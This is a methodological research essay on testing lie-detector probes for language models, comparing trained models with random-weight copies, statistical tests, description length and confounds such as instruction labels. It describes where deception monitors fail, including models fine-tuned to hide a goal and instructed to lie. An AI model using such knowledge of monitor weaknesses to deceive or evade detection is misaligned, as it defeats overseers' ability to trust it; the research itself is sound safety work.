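A probe that has learned the vocabulary of deception should also raise false alarms on honest text about deception. Apollo Research found that its probe wrongly flagged honest confessions, in which a model admitted to an earlier deception. Natarajan and colleagues cite later work in which probes of this type flagged fiction and harmless role-play. One study they cite concluded that such probes mostly distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

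These alarms don't all have to come from individual words. A trained model may represent the topic of deception, or the difference between fact and fiction, across many wordings. An untrained copy would lack this representation, so a probe that only detected the topic could still score much higher on the trained model. It is therefore useful to include honest text about lying in a test set, even when the probe scores low on the untrained model.

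Von Klinski and colleagues made a second version of the persona dataset in which the system prompt no longer predicts the label, because the truthful and the false reply to each question both follow the same persona prompt. For example, the flat-earther's prompt now comes before both a correct statement that the Earth is round and the persona's denial. The table shows what can happen when this cue is removed. It gives AUROCs for six linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, where a higher score means that the probe ranks truthful replies above false ones more reliably.

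| What the probe was trained on | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest (Apollo Research's recipe) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" (the recipe of Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
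| Truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The two probes that fell below chance were trained on data in which an instruction revealed the label, unlike the three most stable probes. One exception is an older probe that was also trained on contrasting instructions but fell only from 0.921 to 0.824.

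A probe that relied only on the prompt would give both replies nearly the same score, for an AUROC of about 0.5, so losing the prompt as a cue can't explain scores below that. To reach 0.328, the probe must respond to something that makes truthful replies score as more deceptive, such as whether the reply is the one the prompt calls for. Von Klinski and colleagues found that the truthful reply was also less likely under the persona prompt, which could mislead a probe that detects how expected a reply is.

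EleutherAI saw similar reversals after the competition, when it tested five fixed linear probes on a wide range of deception data. Each probe worked very well on at least one dataset and scored significantly below chance on at least one other. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a probe ranked instructed lies above matching truthful replies almost perfectly but was at or near chance on lies that the models told without instruction.

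### In what sense the floor is a lower bound

A probe on an untrained model is itself a text classifier. The random weights contain no information about the trained model, so the probe can use only the text and the training labels. Its expected score therefore can't exceed that of the best text classifier anyone could build from the same labels without access to the trained model. Write F for the floor, T for the score of that best text classifier and S for the score of the probe on the trained model. Then

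F ≤ T, and so S − F ≥ S − T

The floor is a lower bound on how well the labels can be predicted from the text alone, so the gap between the floor and the probe's score is an upper bound on what the trained model's activations add. In an invented example, the floor is 0.75, a good text classifier scores 0.88 and the probe scores 0.92. The gap is 0.17, but the activations add at most 0.04 to what can be predicted from the text.

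The floor can be well below T because a random-weight network loses cues that a trained reader would use. For example, a random network gives the synonyms "secretly" and "covertly" unrelated vectors. If the lies in the training set contain "secretly" and those in the test set contain "covertly", the weight that the probe learned for the first word doesn't help with the second. A classifier with pretrained word vectors would treat the two words as similar and recognize both.

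Word order can also determine the label. "The model told the user the truth and misled the auditor" has the same words as "The model told the auditor the truth and misled the user". If only lies to users count as deceptive, word counts cannot distinguish the two sentences. A random network preserves some information about position, but averaging blurs it, and the probe would need many examples to learn what each arrangement means.

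An untrained model can lose cues that word counts keep, as the untrained OLMo-2 did with moral words. Researchers should therefore also run a word-count classifier and compare the probe with whichever baseline scores higher.

Stronger text classifiers can find information about the label even when no single word gives it away. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and followed each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is a lie after the first 60 questions and honest after the others. Three language models judging the conversations scored between 0.66 and 0.76. With 60 examples of each kind, the score of a judge guessing at random has a standard error of about 0.05, so even the lowest result is well above chance.

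The judges seem to have used their own knowledge. Qwen 3.5 9B's success or failure at answering a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, because models trained on similar text tend to learn similar facts. An untrained network has learned no facts, so a probe on it should score close to 0.5 on these conversations. A probe on Gemma that scored 0.80 would beat that baseline by about 0.30, even though another model could do as well from the text alone.

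A single text classifier is not enough to determine T. On the harder of the competition's two validation datasets, the organizers' language-model judge averaged an AUROC of 0.56 over three model families, which on its own would suggest that the text revealed almost nothing. EleutherAI raised the average to 0.88 without using the suspect models' activations. It had the judge answer the question itself, rewrite the reply as a plain list of factual claims, and then give a verdict on the whole reply.

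*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* uses "lower bound" more loosely, for a word-statistics classifier that a useful probe ought to beat. This is a sensible standard, but a probe on a trained model can score below the classifier, since training sometimes makes individual words harder to recover.

### Building a dataset with a lower floor

The most direct remedy is to make each cue equally common under both labels. Minimal pairs help because the two examples in each pair differ only in the words that decide the label. Topic and format then can't separate the two examples, and length can do so only if the deciding words differ in length. But those words can still reveal the label. If every deceptive example had "hid" where its honest partner had "reported", a word-count classifier would score 1.0.

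Wu and Wei avoid this in their truth dataset by swapping answers between statements. The false version of "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" ends in "United States Marine Corps", which is the right answer for someone else. Most answers therefore appear in both true and false statements. Wu and Wei also dropped facts in which the subject and the answer share a word, but similar spellings still revealed some answers, for example in the given-name and subclass relations.

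Their sycophancy dataset extends the method to conversations. A user makes one of the two claims, and the assistant agrees in the same words each time, for example "Yes, that's right." The label depends on whether the claim is false, so neither the agreement nor the user's tone predicts it. Each of the ten conversation formats appears equally often with both labels.

Harmful requests are more difficult, because a harmful request and its harmless twin need different words. Wu and Wei had Claude write the pairs while a program counted which words kept appearing on only one side. Once a word had a surplus of 30 pairs on one side, the program listed it for use on the other side in later pairs. Some imbalance remained. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896, and later editing cut this surplus to 7,377. With about 523,000 pairs,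 a classifier that used only this word would score 0.507. One such word helps a classifier very little, but a classifier can combine thousands of them.

Another approach makes the label depend on two parts of the text together. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 conversations, about three-quarters of which add a follow-up question to an existing example. In one group, the assistant first gives a truthful or a false answer. The user then asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. The label records whether this last reply is false.

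| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Yes | Honest |
| Truthful | No | False |
| False | Yes | False |
| False | No | Honest |

These four conversations have the same structure as the four statements about Paris, Rome, France and Italy. Each first answer and each reply appears once under each label, so the word vectors of the two honest conversations add up to the same total as those of the two false ones. If an untrained network only added up word vectors, a linear probe would score exactly 0.5 on these conversations. The score is less certain to be 0.5 when the network has nonlinear layers or when the wording of the follow-up varies. Hollinsworth and colleagues varied that wording to make the data more diverse. They also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and the number of messages.

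The scoring method can also remove cues. For many of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues put "Yes." and then "No." into the assistant's last turn and used the difference between the two probe scores. In a network that only adds up words, everything before the answer contributes equally to both scores of a linear probe and cancels out. The difference then depends only on the two answers and the length of the conversation, which determines the answers' share of the average. The conversation's wording therefore can't affect the ranking. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used more powerful, nonlinear probes, for which the cancellation is only partial.

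The second version of the persona dataset uses identical prompts, which removes cues from the instructions but not from the replies. In one example, the truthful reply appeals to evidence and expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist's reply begins with "It's obvious". A probe trained on some of these personas might learn such phrases and use them to classify the other personas' replies. Having the model give true and false answers in the same form, such as a bare yes or no, would reduce this problem, as long as each answer is correct equally often.

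Testing on held-out templates helps with cues that are hard to balance. With ten scenarios, a researcher can train on eight and test on the other two, where names and stock phrases from the first eight are no help. The split must also keep the members of a pair together, or the untrained score can fall below chance, as it did with Marks's city statements. Holding out templates doesn't remove cues that all the scenarios share, such as an order to lie, so it works best when combined with identical prompts.

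The strictest design uses the same text for both labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models that both denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. With the models' written reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure, and the wording revealed little or nothing about which model was lying. An untrained network should therefore score close to 0.5, while a probe on the fine-tuned models scored 0.995. Two models can differ in their activations for reasons unrelated to lying, and with only one pair, such a difference could favour the right answer by luck. But the probe was not trained on these models, and at a threshold set on other data it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

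## Measuring the gap between trained and untrained models

A probe's score varies somewhat from one randomly initialized copy of a model to the next, so a comparison with a single copy can mislead. If researchers repeat the probing on 20 or more such copies, they can test whether the trained model's score is higher than chance would explain. They need a separate measure for the size of the gap, because a small advantage and a large one can have the same p-value.

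### Testing against many random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the comparison a Monte Carlo test, which judges a result against many simulated ones. The researcher makes B random copies of the model, repeats the whole probing procedure on each, including fitting a new probe, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

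Suppose training had no effect on the probe's score. With 20 random copies there would be 21 scores, and the trained model's score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It would come first with probability 1/21, or 0.048, and first or second with probability 2/21, or 0.095. So p is the chance of ranking at least this high by luck. The 1s in the formula's numerator and denominator both count the trained model. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes the same point about tests that shuffle data. Once the original arrangement is included among the draws, the formula is the share of draws that score at least as high as the original.

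With 20 untrained copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, even if the trained model scores 1.0 and every copy scores 0.5. If one copy matches the trained model, p rises to 0.095, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 if no more than four copies match the trained model.

Leaving out the two 1s and reporting the plain share of copies that did as well as the trained model would produce too many false positives, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 copies, the plain share is at or below 0.05 whenever at most one copy matches the trained model. That happens by luck in 2 of 21 cases, so the test would give false positives 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. The plain share can also be zero, which would wrongly imply that luck could not have produced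 the result. Phipson and Smyth wrote for geneticists, who often run thousands of tests at once. If 30,000 genes have no effect and each test uses 1,000 shuffles, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them.

Probing has the same problem on a smaller scale when researchers test every layer. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so at a threshold of 0.05 about four would pass by luck if training had no effect. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 80, but a p-value that small requires at least 1,599 random copies. Twenty copies are enough if researchers instead run one test on the best layer's score. They find the best layer of the trained model and of each random copy in the same way, then compare the scores.

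The formula is valid for any number of copies, but 19, 99 or 999 are convenient because they make the false-positive rate at the 0.05 threshold exactly 5% (*Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*). More copies make the p-value more repeatable. By the calculation in *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, estimating a p-value near 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 1,900 draws. With 100 copies the standard error is about 0.02, so the difference between a reported 0.04 and 0.06 means little.

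The test needs no further training of the language model. The researcher runs each random copy on the texts once and saves the activations. Fitting a probe to them is quick.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, two with BERT and one with Pythia-160m.

In the film-review task, every layer of the trained model beat guessing, but none was distinguishable from the random copies. The researchers took 1,000 IMDb reviews and, at each layer, averaged the activations over a review's tokens before fitting the probe. They used 10-fold cross-validation, which trains the probe on nine tenths of the reviews, tests it on the rest, and rotates until every review has been in the test set once. The averaging makes the result less surprising, because words such as "wonderful" and "terrible" reveal much of a review's sentiment,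 and an average over random activations is close to a weighted word count.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Each probe had 768 weights but only 900 training reviews, which may be too few for a probe to make good use of the trained activations.

For parts of speech, the researchers took 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a labelled set of news text, and trained one logistic regression probe per layer on the activations of individual tokens. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, the only ones that remained significantly better than the random copies. The advantage over the random copies was also much smaller than the advantage over always choosing the most common label. So some positive findings can fail this test while others pass, even within one model and task.

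The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m's activations. The baseline was a set of random copies of the model that kept the trained embeddings. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the average random copy. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation for the gap, although the copies still reached an R² of about 0.38 at the last layer.

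### How large the gap is

Suppose a deception probe scores an AUROC of 0.97 on a trained model, and the same procedure on 20 copies of the model with random weights gives an average of 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.01 and a highest score of 0.82. These figures are invented to illustrate what each measure adds.

The floor is 0.80, so the gap is 0.97 − 0.80 = 0.17. No probe can score above 1.0, so the largest possible gap was 0.20. The normalized gap is the share of this that the trained model achieved:

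normalized gap = (trained score − floor) / (1 − floor) = 0.17 / 0.20 = 0.85

The probe on a random copy ranks a deceptive text and an honest one in the wrong order 20% of the time, compared with 3% for the probe on the trained model, so training removed 85% of the errors.

Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the random scores gives an effect size of 0.17 / 0.01 = 17. No random copy reached 0.97, so p = 1/21 = 0.048.

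Now suppose the dataset has stronger lexical cues. The random copies average 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.005 and a maximum of 0.96, while the trained model still scores 0.97.

| Measure | Floor of 0.80 | Floor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained AUROC | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gap | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Largest possible gap | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Normalized gap | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Effect size | 17 | 4 |
| p-value with 20 copies | 0.048 | 0.048 |

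With a floor of 0.95, even a probe with perfect access to the model's beliefs could gain only 0.05. A small gap on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant information. The normalized gap partly corrects for this, but it is sensitive to noise when the floor is high. Raising the trained score from 0.97 to 0.98 increases the normalized gap from 0.40 to 0.60 with a floor of 0.95, but only from 0.85 to 0.90 with a floor of 0.80. It is usually better to use a dataset with fewer cues.

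The normalized gap also needs care when the floor is below chance, which can happen if the training and test sets depend on each other. With a trained score of 0.90 and a floor of 0.40, the normalized gap is 0.83, but it is 0.80 if chance (0.50) replaces the floor. Researchers should fix the train-test split first, or at least report both figures.

None of these measures accounts for the choice of test texts. Every random copy is scored on the same texts, so the standard deviation of 0.01 reflects only differences between random weights. With 200 deceptive and 200 honest test texts, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02 from the choice of texts alone. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty for the gap by bootstrapping. They resample the test texts with replacement, recompute the trained and random scores, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting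 gaps is an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true gap. If several texts come from the same scenario, researchers should resample whole scenarios, because a probe tends to get such texts right or wrong together.

### Why significance sets no required size

The p-value in the example depends only on how many random copies match the trained model, so it is 0.048 whether the gap is 0.17 or 0.02. It would be 0.048 even if the trained model had scored 0.821, just above the best copy at 0.82. With 1,000 copies, the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.001, but the gap would be about the same. A very low p-value may therefore reflect how many copies the researcher had the compute to run more than how well the probe works.

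The effect size divides the gap by the standard deviation of the random copies' scores, so it can be large even when the gap is small. Wide networks with random weights tend to preserve information about the input words about equally well, so their scores may be very close together. If the standard deviation were 0.001, a gap of 0.005 would be five standard deviations but too small to matter for almost any purpose.

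The null hypothesis that the trained model's score could have come from a copy with random weights is also very easy to reject, because pretraining changes almost everything about a network, including how well it represents ordinary words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing findings that random networks can reproduce "a very low bar". A probe that fails the test has a problem, but passing shows only that training made some difference to the score.

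How large the gap should be depends on the claim. For example, to support the claim that a deception probe depends mainly on something the model learned, the gap should be larger than the untrained baseline's margin over chance. A gap of 0.17 is too small over a baseline of 0.80, which is already 0.30 above chance, but would be large enough over a baseline of 0.60. Researchers can choose such a standard before they see the scores and require the lower end of the gap's bootstrap range to meet it.

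### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that if a probe is meant to measure how much information activations contain about a label, we know the answer before running the probe.

Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label T and an activation R,

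I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains when we know the activation. If half the texts are deceptive, H(T) is 1 bit. The activation then has 1 bit of information about the label if it determines the label, and none if the two are unrelated.

Processing a text can lose information about its label but never add any (the data-processing inequality). A language model computes its activations from the text, so the activations can't contain more information about the label than the text does. If different texts always produce different activations, the activations can't contain less either, because one could in principle recover the text from them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

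Random weights give any two prompts different activations with probability 1. An untrained Llama's activations therefore contain as much information about deception as the trained model's, so the gap between the two models is always zero when measured in information.

The argument applies when the text and one fixed network determine the activations, as in most deception datasets, which use one model. It doesn't apply when the same text comes from two different models, only one of which is lying, as in the test with two fine-tuned models that both denied having a hidden goal. The text then contains no information about the label, but the activations can reveal which model produced them.

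Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show how far a real probe can be from the best possible one. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector whatever its context. BERT's activations also identify the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about its part of speech. For each of 11 languages, they trained 50 neural-network probes of different sizes and kept the best. BERT did better in only five. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText, so BERT appeared to have lost information. They attribute such results to the limited training data, which left the BERT probe further from the best possible one. A probe can do worse on a trained model than on its random copies for the same reason.

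### What the gap measures instead

The usual reply is that the gap measures how easily a probe can extract the label, and Pimentel and colleagues accept that this is a meaningful question. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can use only the original. Training can likewise put the label in a form that a linear probe can find from a few hundred examples, whereas finding it in an untrained model's activations might take millions of examples or a far more complex probe.

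Ease of extraction also matters in practice because a monitor has to work with the labels that researchers can collect. The model's own later layers are similarly limited, since each applies a fairly simple operation to the activations it receives. Pimentel and colleagues mention this as a reason to prefer simple probes, even though they recommend the most accurate probe for estimating information.

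The gap depends on the model, the probe and the amount of training data. With few labels, the probes on the trained and untrained models are both near chance, so the gap is close to zero. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough probe, both could approach the accuracy of the best possible text classifier, and the gap would shrink again. The gap is largest somewhere in between. For Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech classifiers, it grew from about 3 points to 15 when they cut the training data to 1%. A single gap is therefore hard to interpret without the number of labels, and measuring the gap at several label counts is more informative.

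### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reduces such a curve to one number. In its thought experiment, Alice and Bob both have the activations for a dataset, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, she can use it to shorten the message. The length of the shortest message measures how easily the labels can be extracted.

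Alice could send each honest-or-deceptive label separately, using 1 bit for each. If she and the receiver have the same probe, she can use fewer bits. A label to which the probe gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so a label at 0.95 takes 0.07 bits and one at 0.5 takes a full bit. When the probe is confidently wrong and gives the correct label a probability of only 0.001, that label takes about 10 bits.

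Bob doesn't start with a probe, so the message also has to pay for one. In the online code, Alice sends a first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ q_i

where the sum runs over all later examples and q_i is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label. The table shows an invented dataset of 800 texts, half of them deceptive.

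| Labels sent | Labels available for training | Bits, trained model | Bits, random copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 60 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | | 290 | 390 |

With 400 training labels, both probes predict the next block equally well, at 0.2 bits per label, so comparing them only at that point would show no gap. But the total over all blocks is 100 bits higher for the random copy, because its probe needed more examples to become equally good.

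The variational code charges for the probe directly. Alice sends a description of the probe's weights and then the labels, compressed with that probe:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ q_i]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution Alice learns from the data, and KL is the number of extra bits needed to describe β to someone who expects α. The second term is the average number of bits needed to send the labels when the weights come from β. A weight whose exact value hardly matters takes few bits, because Alice can describe it roughly. The online code is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

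Voita and Titov tried both codes on the LSTM language model ELMo and on a copy that kept the trained embeddings but had random matrices in every layer above them. The table gives results for the first layer above the embeddings, with online code lengths in thousands of bits. The reductions are calculated from their figures.

| Task | Accuracy, trained / random | Reduction in errors | Code length, trained / random | Reduction in length |
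|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 49% | 192 / 294 | 35% |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% / 77.6% | 39% | 570 / 1,081 | 47% |
| Role in an event (who did what to whom) | 91.9% / 84.4% | 48% | 212 / 365 | 42% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% / 90.7% | 24% | 51 / 65 | 22% |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2% / 69.1% | 20% | 8.8 / 11.8 | 25% |

Voita and Titov argue that the difference between trained and random models shows up in description length but not in accuracy. The raw accuracy gap for parts of speech does look negligible, at 2.1 percentage points. But the reduction in errors (the normalized gap for accuracy) is about as large as the reduction in code length, so much of description length's apparent advantage comes from reporting a ratio instead of a difference.

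A stronger reason to use description length is that it depends less on arbitrary choices. Voita and Titov compared real part-of-speech labels with random ones in ten probe settings, using ELMo's embedding layer. In eight of the settings, the random labels wrongly appeared easier to extract when judged by accuracy, but they never did when judged by description length. The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy also changed with the probe's random seed, while the ranking by description length stayed the same.

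The two codes don't always rank the trained and random models the same way. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at the second layer was slightly shorter for the random copy than for trained ELMo (54.3 against 56.8), but the online code was clearly longer for the random copy (65 against 55).

For a deception probe, the online code length could replace AUROC in the Monte Carlo test, with shorter codes counting as higher scores. This would be particularly useful when the floor is close to 1.0, because the probes can still differ in how many labels they need. But code length doesn't separate beliefs from lexical cues. A trained model may shorten the code only because it gives "secretly" and "covertly" similar activations, so a probe needs fewer examples to learn both.

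### What must match between the two runs

The gap between a trained model and its random copies is informative only if they all go through the same procedure, because the choice of probe alone can change the gap greatly. *Probing via Prompting* reports part-of-speech accuracy for trained and random versions of GPT-2 with three kinds of probe.

| Probe | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 | Gap in points |
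|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, last layer | 89.6% | 38.8% | 50.7 |
| Neural network, all layers combined | 94.0% | 47.9% | 46.1 |
| Learned prompt | 94.3% | 13.1% | 81.1 |

On the random model, the learned prompt barely beat always choosing the most common label, which gives 12.6%. It was the most accurate probe on the trained model, so its low score on the random one doesn't mean it is a weak probe in general. The random model's scores are also far below the 95.7% that Voita and Titov report for random ELMo on a similar task. Their random ELMo kept its trained embeddings, while every weight of the random GPT-2 was random, and the GPT-2 probes went through the training data only once. A random-model score from one study therefore can't be combined with a trained-model score from another to measure the gap.

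Researchers must also use the same texts for the trained and untrained copies of the model. An untrained model writes gibberish, so they should generate the replies with the trained model and run them through every copy. They should also fit a new probe to each copy. A probe fitted to the trained model would usually score near 0.5 on an untrained copy's activations, because the direction it learned has no meaning there, and the measured gap would be far too large.

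The trained model and its random copies need the same search over layers and token positions. If a researcher tries all 80 layers of the trained model, reports the best one and tests the random copies only at that layer, the trained model has 80 chances to score well by luck, while each copy has one. Suppose noise gives each layer's score a standard deviation of 0.02 and the layers vary independently. The best of 80 equally good layers would then score about 0.05 too high. Neighbouring layers usually have similar scores, so the real bias should be smaller, but it can still exceed a gap of, say, 0.02 between the trained and untrained models. It is safest to choose each model's layer and token position on a validation set and use the test set only once. The best choice may well differ between models, since a random copy may preserve a cue best in an early layer and a trained model may represent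 it best in a middle one.

The same regularization setting can restrict a probe far more on an untrained model than on a trained one, because activations in an untrained model are often much smaller. If they are ten times smaller, the probe's weights must be ten times larger to produce the same scores, which makes a penalty on squared weights 100 times as large. The stronger restriction would lower the untrained model's baseline score. Researchers can avoid this problem by rescaling each entry of the activations to have the same spread in every model, then choosing the penalty for each model by the same validation procedure. A fixed number of training steps can cause a similar problem, so each probe should train until its score on validation data stops improving.

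The trained and untrained runs need the same number of labels and the same training, validation and test sets, with related texts kept in the same set. Using identical sets also makes the measured gap more precise. Unusually easy test texts tend to raise both scores, so part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

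## Whether a gap shows that a probe reads intent

A deception probe that beats its floor has picked up something that the model acquired in training. It takes a longer argument to conclude that the probe reads an intention to deceive:

1. The probe scores higher on the trained model than on untrained copies, so training produced the signal.
2. The signal is the model's belief about what is true, and not another learned feature such as topic, tone, persona or instruction.
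3. The model uses that belief when it answers.
4. The model uses it with the aim of making someone believe what the model takes to be false.

The untrained comparison supports only step 1. A random-weight model has no beliefs and no representation of tone or character. A researcher who thinks a probe tracks belief and one who thinks it tracks an evasive tone would both expect a much lower score on random weights, so a large gap can't settle their disagreement. Testing against more random copies makes step 1 more certain but doesn't support the other steps. The truth probes of Bao and colleagues have the same limit. The probes' failure on random weights shows that the signal came from pretraining, but pretraining teaches a model many things besides which statements are true.

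### When the true answer is also the expected one

Most truth probes are trained on cases like the ally trials in Jayabahu's game, where the true answer is also the prescribed answer (the one the task calls for). The table shows how two ideal probes, one that detects the true answer and one that detects the prescribed answer, would score the game's trials, including those in which the model should tell a rival the opposite of the true bit.

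| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer | Truth probe | Prescribed-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

On ally trials, both probes have an AUROC of 1.0 for the true bit. On rival trials, the truth probe still has an AUROC of 1.0, but the prescribed-answer probe has an AUROC of 0 because it ranks every pair backwards. A researcher who mistook the prescribed-answer probe for a truth probe might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

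A real probe may track a mixture. Let t be +1 if the true bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, let a be the same for the prescribed answer, and let α be the share of the probe's weight on the truth:

score = αt + (1 − α)a

On ally trials a = t, so the score is t for every value of α. On rival trials a = −t, so the score is (2α − 1)t. If α is 0.4, this is −0.2t, which is lower when the true bit is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it falls from 1.0 on ally trials to 0 on rival trials, even though 40% of the weight is on the truth.

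The usual penalty on large weights makes the probe rely more on whichever quantity the activations represent more strongly. Suppose they represent the true bit with strength p and the prescribed answer with strength q, in directions at right angles. Fitting the probe on ally trials then gives weights proportional to p and q. Its score on rival trials is proportional to (p² − q²)t, so it inverts when q is larger than p. This would explain why, in the models where Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes inverted, those probes ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers and backwards only at later ones, where the network is closer to producing its answer.

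On rival trials, a probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer always add up to 1. The probe that scored 0.006 for the true bit on the reward-trained Gemma therefore detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. Probes don't always invert like this. On two models that learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit, ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit.

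An ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded system prompts and fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe fitted on another prompt and left unchanged scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. A researcher who measured the gap on ally trials would therefore have compared the same high score with the floor for both probes.

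Training on both ally and rival trials solved the problem in this game, but it also used about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement. More importantly, this training requires labelled examples of deception, which researchers may not have for a model they have never caught lying.

Jayabahu tested whether the probe was only reading the bit from the prompt by making a version in which the model must work the bit out. For example, one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and the bit is 1 if the first queue holds fewer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit, it was readable by layer 4. A probe fitted on two wordings of the task scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two other wordings in the later layers. This is better evidence that the probe reads something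 the model has computed, although no model deceived reliably in this version.

### What the instruction label measures

Apollo Research's recipe has a similar confound, because its label records which instruction came before the text. If a model lies at rate d₁ after the honest instruction and d₂ after the deceptive one, and the two instructions are equally common, the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" in a share

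½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of cases where the instructions call for different answers. With lying rates of 2% and 90%, the two labels agree 94% of the time. A probe could therefore do very well as a lie detector by tracking only the instruction.

Natarajan and colleagues interpret such probes as detecting the intention that the instruction produces. This can be tested by keeping the deceptive instruction and comparing the trials on which the model obeys it with those on which it doesn't. Jayabahu did this for trials with rivals. Only two of the five wordings gave enough examples of both, and the probes scored 0.607 and 0.080. These are small tests on one game, but they don't support the view that an instruction probe reliably detects whether the model goes on to lie. Jayabahu also inserted replies that stated no value for the bit. The probes still separated the two instructions, although none of the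 replies contained a lie.

### Properties that go with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann object to truth probes on both experimental and conceptual grounds. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* summarizes their experiment, in which they trained small neural networks on LLaMA-30B's activations for true and false statements and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. The probes still did poorly when the training data also included the original versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about another topic. They had apparently learned something like "true and contains no negation".

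The conceptual objection is that better data can't remove every such alternative. Researchers have to train probes on statements they can label with confidence, which excludes disputed claims, such as whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment. Among the remaining statements, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are commonly believed or easy to verify online. If some labels are wrong because the researchers share a common misconception, a probe for common belief will match the labels better than a probe for truth.

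Bao and colleagues reply that the model, not the probing method, is responsible for the failure on negation. The same simple probes that failed with Llama-2-7B passed on most or all topics with more capable models. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". Since the same method failed on one model and worked on others, the difference is plausibly in how the models represent truth.

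This answers the experimental objection better than the conceptual one. A probe needed only an AUROC above 0.5 to pass, so passing didn't mean that it was accurate. A probe for common belief would also pass the negation test as easily as a probe for truth, because adding "not" to a commonly believed statement usually produces one that few people believe.

Von Klinski and colleagues take a more direct approach. They name an alternative and build a dataset in which it points the opposite way from truth:

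- For likelihood, the prompt contains earlier questions with false answers and a scoring rule that rewards them. This makes the next false answer more likely than the true one.
- For a persona's belief, the prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express it.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The true answer breaks the formatting instruction and the false one follows it.

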